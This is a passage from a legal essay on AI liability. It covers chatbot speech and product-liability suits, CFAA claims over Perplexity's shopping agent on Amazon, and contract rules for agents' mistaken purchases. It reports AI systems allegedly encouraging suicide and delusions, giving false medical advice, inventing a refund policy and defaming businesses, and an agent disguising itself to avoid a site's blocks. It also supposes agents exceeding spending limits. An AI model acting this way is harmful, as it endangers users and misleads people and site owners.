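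Munich's regional court has gone further than any of these American judges. Google's AI Overviews had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other firms. The court issued a temporary injunction and held Google directly liable, according to a Techdirt post by Glyn Moody. It treated an overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, which points to other people's pages. The order is preliminary, and Germany has no immunity as broad as the one *Zeran* read into Section 230, but an American judge could draw the same distinction from that section's words "in whole or in part".

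### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations.

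On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. The company had compared its app to video games and other media that the First Amendment protects. Conway thought the comparisons did not explain why words that a language model strings together are expressive, and she drew on Barrett's doubts in *Moody*. She left the question open until she had more evidence, although headlines announced that chatbots have no right to free speech.

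Conway ruled more firmly on product liability, holding that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia alleged that the app did not verify users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of defects like these. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including one against Google as a component supplier.

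In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review Conway's order. The order was only a trial judge's refusal to dismiss, but lawyers in nearly every later chatbot case cite it because it is the fullest discussion of the two theories.

### Whose speech would it be?

The argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's reply from a damages claim has four premises:

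1. Text that conveys ideas or information is speech, whatever machine delivers it.
2. The speech belongs to someone the First Amendment protects, or someone has a right to receive it.
3. An award of damages restricts speech, as a statute can.
4. The reply does not fall into a category of speech that the Constitution leaves unprotected.

The third premise has been secure since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which applied the First Amendment to libel suits. The fourth depends on the chatbot's reply, since threats, fraud and defamation get little or no protection. The Supreme Court's 2011 decision to protect video games supports the first premise, but people wrote those games. The first premise therefore depends on the second, for which there are three candidates for the speaker or listener.

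The developer is one possible speaker. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that a company expresses itself through its choices about how a model should answer. *Moody* supports their argument, since it protects a company that arranges other people's posts even if it wrote none of them. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), objects that a developer neither knows nor intends what the model will tell a particular user, and that nobody can communicate a message they have not formed. Salib's objection is strongest for replies that surprise the developer and weakest for those the developer deliberately trained the model to give, such as a refusal to insult a religious group.

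In some cases, the user is more plausibly the speaker. If the tenant has a chatbot draft a letter to her city council and then sends it, the letter is her speech, just as if she had used a word processor. But if only she reads the chatbot's reply, she hasn't expressed anything through it.

The remaining possible basis for protecting a chatbot's output is the user's right to read it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the addressees' rights and did not ask whether the foreign publishers had any. A user could likewise have a right to read a chatbot's answer about abortion or an election even if no one counts as its speaker. *Lamont* may not extend that far, however, because the Court wrote in 1976 that freedom of speech "presupposes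 a willing speaker". The foreign propagandists were people, but a model may not count as a willing speaker.

The listener's right is a good reason to strike down a law that forbids chatbots to discuss a subject, but it fits poorly as a defence against Garcia, whose son was the listener. Courts will therefore probably apply the First Amendment to much chatbot output when a state tries to censor it, while still allowing some claims by injured users. A related dispute over social media supports this forecast. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on children's feeds and told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what will interest a user are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

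### The argument that it is a defective product

A claimant who relies on product law must persuade the court that the chatbot is a product, that some feature of its design was unreasonably dangerous, that the claim concerns that feature and not the ideas in the text, and that the feature caused an injury the law recognizes.

Courts have long refused to treat a book's contents as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its information. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. It added that software that fails to produce its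 intended result might also be a product. By this reasoning, a chatbot is like the encyclopedia when it explains mushrooms, but closer to the chart, and so to a product, when it calculates a dose.

In many states, claimants must identify a reasonable alternative design to show a defect. Garcia could point to age checks, and the parents of a suicidal teenager can propose that the system end certain conversations. Someone like Starbuck would have more trouble because the company can reply that any model that answers open questions sometimes produces false statements. He could propose a filter that blocks statements about a person who has complained, a modest change that a court could understand.

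The distinction between design and ideas is the hardest part of the argument. Infinite scrolling works the same way whatever a user is looking at, so a jury can at least try to ignore the posts. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user is also a design choice, but it affects only the chatbot's words. Meta could also blame the people who posted the content, whereas an AI company designed the system that wrote the chatbot's replies. A product claim against an AI company therefore avoids Section 230 more easily than one against a social network, but it raises First Amendment problems sooner.

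Causation is the remaining obstacle. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They blame features such as ChatGPT's memory, humanlike warmth and tendency to validate what he wrote. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms by getting around the safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also listed Section 230 among its defences, so *Raine* is one of the few cases in which a court could rule directly on whether that law protects chatbot output.

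Causation is even harder to prove when the user harms someone else. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A publisher or a manufacturer could make the same arguments, so a court could accept them without classifying the output. The Tumbler Ridge families may have an advantage here because OpenAI had banned that shooter's first account months before the attack.

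Two newer suits involve different injuries. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The first suit resembles *Garcia* because the plaintiff complains about missing safeguards. The pastor's claim is closer to the mushroom case because it concerns what the chatbot told him, although a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can ask about a user's symptoms and tailor its answer to them.

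If courts keep Conway's distinction, plaintiffs' lawyers will frame as many claims as they can as claims about design, as they did against social media companies. Claims over missing age checks or the lack of a way to end a dangerous conversation have a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. The chance is lower for a claim over a single wrong answer, unless a legislature creates a duty, as some states have begun to do for companion chatbots.

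### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union has settled part of this question by defining software as a product in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. The preamble includes AI systems in that definition. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. When judging whether a product is defective, courts have to consider its ability to keep learning after release.

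The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. It can make a similar presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. Compensation covers medically recognized psychological harm as well as physical injury, which matters for suits like Raine's. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so the tenant could not use it to recover her $800 either.

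Even so, the preamble keeps the old distinction between a product and its information by excluding information, such as the contents of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the earlier directive, an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a painful reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

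If a chatbot gave the same advice, the injured user would argue that the software was defective because it generated a dangerous instruction. The company would answer that the software worked and only the information was wrong. The user has the better argument, because the chatbot's software produced the mistake, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's. But the directive does not expressly settle this, and national courts will probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

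## Who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does

The tenant's agent filed her claim on the county court's website. If the site's operator had banned AI agents, it might accuse the tenant or the AI company of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the American anti-hacking statute. Which of them it could accuse would depend on the meaning of "access", which the statute doesn't define.

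### Trespass by computer

Congress wrote the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to protect government computers and machines holding financial or national security data. In 1996 it extended the law to any "protected computer", which now includes almost every web server. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but a company can also sue under it. As Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, set out the elements, the company must show that the defendant:

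1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization or beyond what was authorized,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

The idea of access without authorization comes from trespass law, which forbids entering land without the owner's permission, even if the entry does no damage. The comparison works well for a stranger who guesses a password, but less well for an online account, because both the customer and the company that runs the computer seem to have a say in who may enter.

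In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Orin Kerr proposed treating a shared password like a shared key. A friend who logs in to run an errand for the account holder would have the account holder's authorization, but a friend who logs in for his own purposes would not.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, let a website's owner override its users' permission. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it used its members' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to send invitations to their friends. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched addresses and kept going. The court held that the members' permission arguably authorized Power to access Facebook's computers at first, but not after Facebook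 objected.

The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown him out, he cannot return just because his friend still consents. The example is persuasive mostly because of the shotgun. The bank's case would be much less appealing if it had thrown him out for comparing its fees with a competitor's.

Two later decisions narrowed the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his motive. Justice Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either may or may not enter a given part of a computer. A footnote left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate,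 or whether a contract or policy can too.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the data company hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a page open to everyone requires no authorization to view, so copying it was probably not access "without authorization". But hiQ lost the wider dispute. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that the trial court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

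Precedent therefore seemed to favor Amazon when it sued Perplexity in November 2025. A customer's Amazon account is behind a password, unlike a public LinkedIn profile, and Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out, as Facebook had told Power Ventures.

### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI startup, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers reply with instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser sends the resulting requests to Amazon. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF and allies including Mozilla, gave the Ninth Circuit its clearest account of this process. It explains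 that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. The companies mainly disagree about the *user-agent string*, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Identifying the Assistant in this string would have let Amazon block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so. They also dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon had once managed to block the Assistant.

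On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she had earlier called the question close. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon easily met the $5,000 threshold by counting the hours its employees had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect.

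### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Chesney had focused on whose permission counted, but Smith, writing for the panel, first asked who had entered Amazon's computers.

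Smith began with the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. He read "whoever" to mean a person and wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Commentators often quote this phrase, but it could not decide the case alone. "Whoever" includes companies, as Smith acknowledged by quoting a definition that lists them, so Perplexity could still be the one accessing a computer when it uses the Assistant to do so.

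Smith therefore asked whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. He took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren*, where the Supreme Court described it as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, but Smith held that this alone was not entry and that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

He supported this reading with the *rule of lenity*, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies to civil suits under the CFAA, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in criminal and civil cases. Smith thought Amazon's reading would take the statute far from its purpose of preventing hacking and might make ordinary customers accomplices to a federal crime for helping Perplexity gain access.

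The parties had offered him two precedents, and he thought neither fit. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether it had authorization. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge had found no access by a company whose browser extension recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users. That extension only recorded data, whereas the Assistant moves around the site. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, while Amazon quoted Perplexity's own statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

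Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision because it replaces a bad precedent with a better one. Smith's treatment of *Power Ventures* is sound, since a court is not bound by what an earlier panel merely assumed. His account of "entry" is easier to challenge. Someone who remotely steers a drone through a warehouse window has arguably entered the warehouse. Amazon argued, in effect, that Perplexity's servers were steering, while Smith's answer depends on seeing the user as the one in control.

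The opinion is weakest on California's computer crime statute, which also forbids *causing* a computer to be accessed without permission. A company that supplies the instructions for navigating a site has plausibly caused the access. Smith acknowledged that the state's definition of access might be broader, but held in a single paragraph that the user was still the person responsible.

Smith also found that Amazon had shown little harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, but he doubted that customers who had chosen to use it would blame Amazon for that. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's.

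Smith limited the ruling to the technology described in the filings and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." He did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or whether on other facts it might control the Assistant "in such a way as to gain entry" to Amazon's servers. The panel also did not decide the question of authorization, so *Power Ventures* remains good law on that point. In a footnote, Smith added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

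### Paper towels

According to FindLaw, Amazon petitioned on August 18 for a rehearing by a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex (2026), it complained that Smith had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Its best argument used an example reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored login and clicks through the pages. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit its store.

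The court refused to rehear Amazon's case on September 10 and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Such a refusal does not mean that the judges agree with every part of the opinion, so Amazon can raise the paper towels example again. Smith's reading of "access" now binds the federal trial courts in the nine states, but his view of Amazon's chances is only preliminary.

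The evidence may still change. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. If Amazon could show that those servers contacted Amazon's directly, that would disprove the factual premise Smith relied on most.

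### Four variations

Smith's conclusion depends on how Comet works. Changing the agent's design, or the way people use it, can make one of his steps fail.

| Variation | Step that fails | Who might then have "accessed" the site |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs wholly on the developer's servers | The developer's computers never contact the site | Probably the developer |
| It acts overnight without a prompt | The user directs the visit | The user, the developer or nobody |
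| The site has expressly banned it | None | Still the user |
| Many agents act together | The developer only assists individual users | The developer, if it coordinates them |

Some agents, such as OpenAI's cloud browser, run in the cloud instead of working through the user's computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that these agents carry a greater legal risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting directly to other companies' sites. If a court found that the developer had accessed the site, *Power Ventures* would apply, and a letter from the site's owner could end the developer's authorization.

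The developer could draw a reasonable defence from copyright law. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its computers. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made the copies, because they chose what to record and pressed the button. By that reasoning, a user who tells a cloud agent to buy a particular book could be the one accessing the shop's website. The comparison is less convincing if the agent makes most of the choices.

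Under Smith's reasoning, the tenant's filing could be lawful if the agent's browser runs on her laptop, but a possible federal offence by OpenAI if it runs in OpenAI's data centre. Developers can respond as Perplexity did, by moving the browser onto the user's machine while keeping the model that makes the decisions on their own servers, but this would not make the site's owner any safer.

Suppose a user tells an agent in January to keep the house stocked, and in March it buys paper towels at 3 a.m. from a shop she has never used. Smith said the Assistant could not work wholly independently because it relied on the user's direction. A standing instruction might be enough direction, much as a person who sets up a monthly bank transfer still makes each payment. But the CFAA requires *intentional* access, and she may not have intended to enter that shop. If she did not, the court would have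 to decide whether the developer controlled the agent enough to count as the one who entered, since a tool cannot break the statute. If the developer did not, then nobody entered in the legal sense, and the rule of lenity supports that reading. Many agents that work overnight will also run in the cloud, which weakens the developer's position.

**Agents the site has banned.** Perplexity won even though Amazon had banned the Assistant twice. A ban removes authorization, but a court considers authorization only if the developer has accessed the site. The ban may matter more for the user. Smith worried that Amazon's theory would make customers accomplices, but under his own theory the customer is the one who accesses Amazon. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring a CFAA claim against users.

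A customer with a valid account would have a good defence. Under *Van Buren*, she is entitled to access the site, and using an agent is arguably one way of doing so. Amazon would answer that its terms deny access to anyone shopping through an unapproved agent. Barrett's footnote left open whether terms can do that. If Amazon cancelled her account and she sent an agent back with a new one, her defence would be much weaker.

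**Many agents together.** Suppose 5,000 people ask their agents for tickets to the same concert, and the developer's servers divide the online queue among the agents to improve everyone's chances. Each request comes from a user's own browser, but no user designed the plan. The ticket seller could argue that the developer's coordination is the kind of control Smith left undecided. Goldman cites a similar 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them.

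The statute works even less well if one agent passes part of its task to another company's agent. The user may not know that the second agent exists, and the second agent's developer may not know that the site objects. In that case, no person has intentionally entered the site without permission, so its owner would have to turn to contract or negligence law.

### The owner's refusal and the user's errand

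In a petition quoted by MLex, Amazon argues that site owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents on their systems. The concern is reasonable, because an agent signed in to a customer's account can spend her money, and criminals could exploit a flaw in the agent. Amazon's spokesperson also compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That comparison leaves out that Amazon's customers already have accounts there and want the agent to use them.

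Perplexity replies that Amazon is trying to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools. EFF calls the decision commonsense because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, also supported Perplexity. Smith added that the injunction would "impair consumer choice".

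Goldman thinks server operators need some legal power to repel attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they should. He adds that if every website could set its own enforceable conditions of entry, people would risk serious liability unless they checked whether they had permission before each visit.

Anti-hacking law is a poor way to settle this because it treats security threats and commercial nuisances alike. Once a court finds access, a site's owner can end authorization by letter, whatever the owner's reason. Amazon has already turned to other methods. On September 20, it began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, with a message saying that continued access would violate its Conditions of Use. Constantin observes that both this block and the new complaint against Perplexity rely on contract law rather than anti-hacking law. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to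 capture customers' login details, while Meta says the agent cannot see passwords.

A rule requiring agents to identify themselves, as OpenAI's cloud browser already does, would mostly benefit site owners, because a site that can recognize an agent can also block it. Users would have a real right to delegate only if the law also limited the reasons a site may block their agents, which the CFAA does not do.

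A proposal in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, would have courts presume that an agent acting for an account holder is authorized to access a site. This is close to Kerr's rule for shared passwords. The location of the agent's browser would also matter less, because a cloud agent would start with the same permission as one on a laptop. The effect would depend on what a site must prove to overcome the presumption. If a letter of objection were enough, the law would return to the rule in *Power Ventures*. If the site had to show a real danger to its systems or customers, Amazon would need better evidence than it gave Smith.

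## Who is bound and who is liable when an agent acts

An AI agent can enter a website lawfully and still order the wrong thing or harm someone its user doesn't know. Contract law determines whether the user must pay for the order, and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, determines who compensates the injured person. Both have old rules about agents, but "agent" in those rules does not mean software.

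### Three meanings of "agent"

In agency law, an *agent* is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the *principal*, under the principal's control, as a lawyer does when settling a case for a client. The agent's contracts bind the principal if the principal authorized them or led the other side to believe they were authorized. An agent who exceeds that authority may have to compensate the other side personally. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it and cannot be an agent in this sense.

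American contract statutes use the term *electronic agent* for a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing each step, such as an online shop's checkout software. A program does not gain authority, duties or money by being classified this way. Most AI agents fit this definition, but they are not agents under agency law, although the companies that run them can be.

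Whether the law treats an AI agent as a legal agent or as a tool can decide a case. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to spend no more than $200 and it spends $900. Under agency law, she could argue that it had no authority to spend that much, and the shop would have to show that she had given the shop reason to think it did. If the software is only her tool, an instruction the shop never saw protects her much less. She also cannot recover the extra $700 from the software.

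PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) confuses two of these meanings in its headline. The court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* decided who had accessed Amazon's computers. It did not consider whether a user has to pay for what an agent buys on Amazon.

### Laths, ribs and moving boxes

Nineteenth-century judges faced a similar problem when a telegraph company garbled a price. A lumber dealer in Bangor, Maine, sent a telegram offering a customer in Philadelphia 800,000 laths, thin strips of wood, at $2.10 per thousand. Western Union left out the word "ten", and the customer accepted at $2.00. The dealer shipped the laths at that price and sued Western Union for the $80 difference. The company argued that the garbled offer had never bound the dealer, so he didn't have to ship anything.

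In 1887, Judge Emery decided *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* for the dealer. He conceded that either rule would be hard on an innocent person. But it was the dealer who had chosen the telegraph, so the message as delivered bound him, and he could then recover his loss from the company. Emery made an exception for a recipient who has reason to suspect an error.

Tennessee's Supreme Court took the opposite view two years later. Produce dealers in Memphis had telegraphed an offer to sell 25,000 pounds of ribs at $6.60 per hundred pounds. The telegram delivered to the buyers in Birmingham, Alabama, gave the price as $6.30, and they paid $1,575 instead of $1,650. Judge Folkes, in *Pepper v. Telegraph Co*, reasoned that the two sides had never agreed to the same terms, so neither could hold the other to a contract. He called the telegraph company an independent contractor because senders had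 no power to supervise its staff or equipment. He seems not to have known of the Maine ruling, since the only directly contrary decision he discussed came from Georgia.

The Memphis dealers still recovered their $75 because they had already shipped the meat when the mistake was discovered, and Folkes thought they had acted reasonably in accepting the lower price. Both sellers got their money back from the telegraph company, so the two courts disagreed only about the sender and the recipient. Courts in Wisconsin and Iowa later sided with Maine, and courts in Mississippi, Kentucky and Idaho sided with Tennessee.

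Suppose the tenant tells an AI agent to buy 10 moving boxes at $4 each, and it orders 100. She could resell the 90 extra boxes for $1 each. If she sends everything back, the shop spends $60 on delivery and restocking.

| | Maine's rule | Tennessee's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a contract for 100 boxes? | Yes, unless the shop should have suspected an error | No |
| What she owes the shop | $400 | Nothing, if she returns the boxes |
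| Who has a claim against the AI company | The tenant, for $270 (90 × $4, less $90 from resale) | The shop, for $60 |

Maine's rule fits AI agents better because the tenant picked the agent, while the shop saw only an order. Folkes relied on the sender's lack of control, but someone using an AI agent can often set a spending limit or ask to confirm each purchase. His reasoning is stronger when the shop has invited AI agents to buy from it, because the shop has then also chosen the method.

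Neither rule helps the tenant much if the AI company's contract limits its liability. Western Union's printed form limited its liability to the price of the telegram unless the sender paid 50% extra to have the message repeated back, which served as a check for errors much as a confirmation screen does now. Courts in Maine and Tennessee refused to enforce such clauses when the company had been negligent. Congress brought interstate telegrams under federal law in 1910, and the Court of Appeals of Tennessee (1926) then upheld a $500 limit against a plaintiff who alleged gross negligence. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the past year. Under that clause, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of her $270.

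The tenant's wrong move-out date is an easier case. Because she approved the form, a court will probably treat the date as her own statement, just as it would if she had signed a paper form without reading it. Judges usually let people correct an innocent mistake in a claim, so the error should do her little harm unless the landlord relied on it or a deadline has passed.

### What the statutes settled

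By the late 1990s, companies were buying and selling through software that no employee watched. Lawyers worried that these deals might not be contracts, since no person had agreed to them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, resolved this in section 14, which allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

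That proviso leaves open whether an order for 100 boxes is attributable to the tenant when she asked for 10, even though she can make a contract through software. The official comments to UETA suggest that it is, because they describe an electronic agent as a tool and make the person who uses it generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

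UETA's rule for mistakes dates from a time when only the shop was likely to have the software. If the tenant herself types 100 instead of 10 on a website that gives her no chance to correct the error, she can cancel by promptly notifying the shop and returning the goods unused. The rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with another person's electronic agent. Here her own AI agent made the error, so she would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake. That law usually lets her escape the contract if the shop had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

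In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This is close to Emery's exception for a suspicious telegram. For example, a shop should suspect a household's order for 10,000 boxes, though it might not suspect an order for 100.

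### Whose knowledge counts?

A rule about what someone "knew" is hard to apply when both sides use software. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems cut the exchange off from outside prices. The exchange then force-sold some customers' positions at the only prices on offer, which B2C2's program had set. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether (another cryptocurrency), worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

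Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly pay 250 times the market price. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades occurred. He had included the extreme price as protection in case market data failed, not to exploit a mistake he foresaw. B2C2 therefore won on the contract claim, 4–1. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. He would have let Quoine cancel them.

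The majority stressed that the program was *deterministic*, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. A language model's developer does not specify the price that an agent will accept in a given sale, so the developer may have no relevant knowledge for a court to examine. Courts could look instead at what the user knew when she gave the instruction, but a user who said only "get a good price" knew very little. Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the trade.

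### A company's own chatbot

Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity", which he called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, 2026). He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

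Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because employers are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia whose decisions do not bind courts. The tribunal found the airline negligent for giving inaccurate information, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot's promise can contractually bind a company.

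*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software company can be an agent of the employers that use its product. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says more than 100 employers that screened applicants with Workday's software rejected him. American anti-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. She reasoned that a supplier of spreadsheets or email would not be an agent because it makes no such decisions.

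The agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, a company with duties and assets, not an AI system, as headlines sometimes suggest. She ruled on the pleadings, so Mobley still has to prove his allegations. In May 2025 she let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who can join his age-discrimination claim. If her theory survives an appeal, it could apply to other AI companies that businesses delegate decisions to, but only under statutes that mention agents.

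### When the bank has to decide

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a consumer must pay for an AI agent's mistaken purchase. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the broader question of liability to consumers "wide open" in June. Banks will probably decide many of these disputes before judges do, because a customer with a small loss is more likely to contest the charge than to sue.

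According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), panelists at a banking conference in November noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. Under federal law, a credit-card customer can contest a charge for goods she did not accept, which would help the tenant if she refused delivery of the boxes. The debit-card rules mainly protect against unauthorized transfers, which they define as transfers by a *person* other than the customer, and software is not a person. Even if the bank treats the AI company as the person who made the transfer, the rules generally do not count the transfer as unauthorized if the tenant gave that company access to her account.

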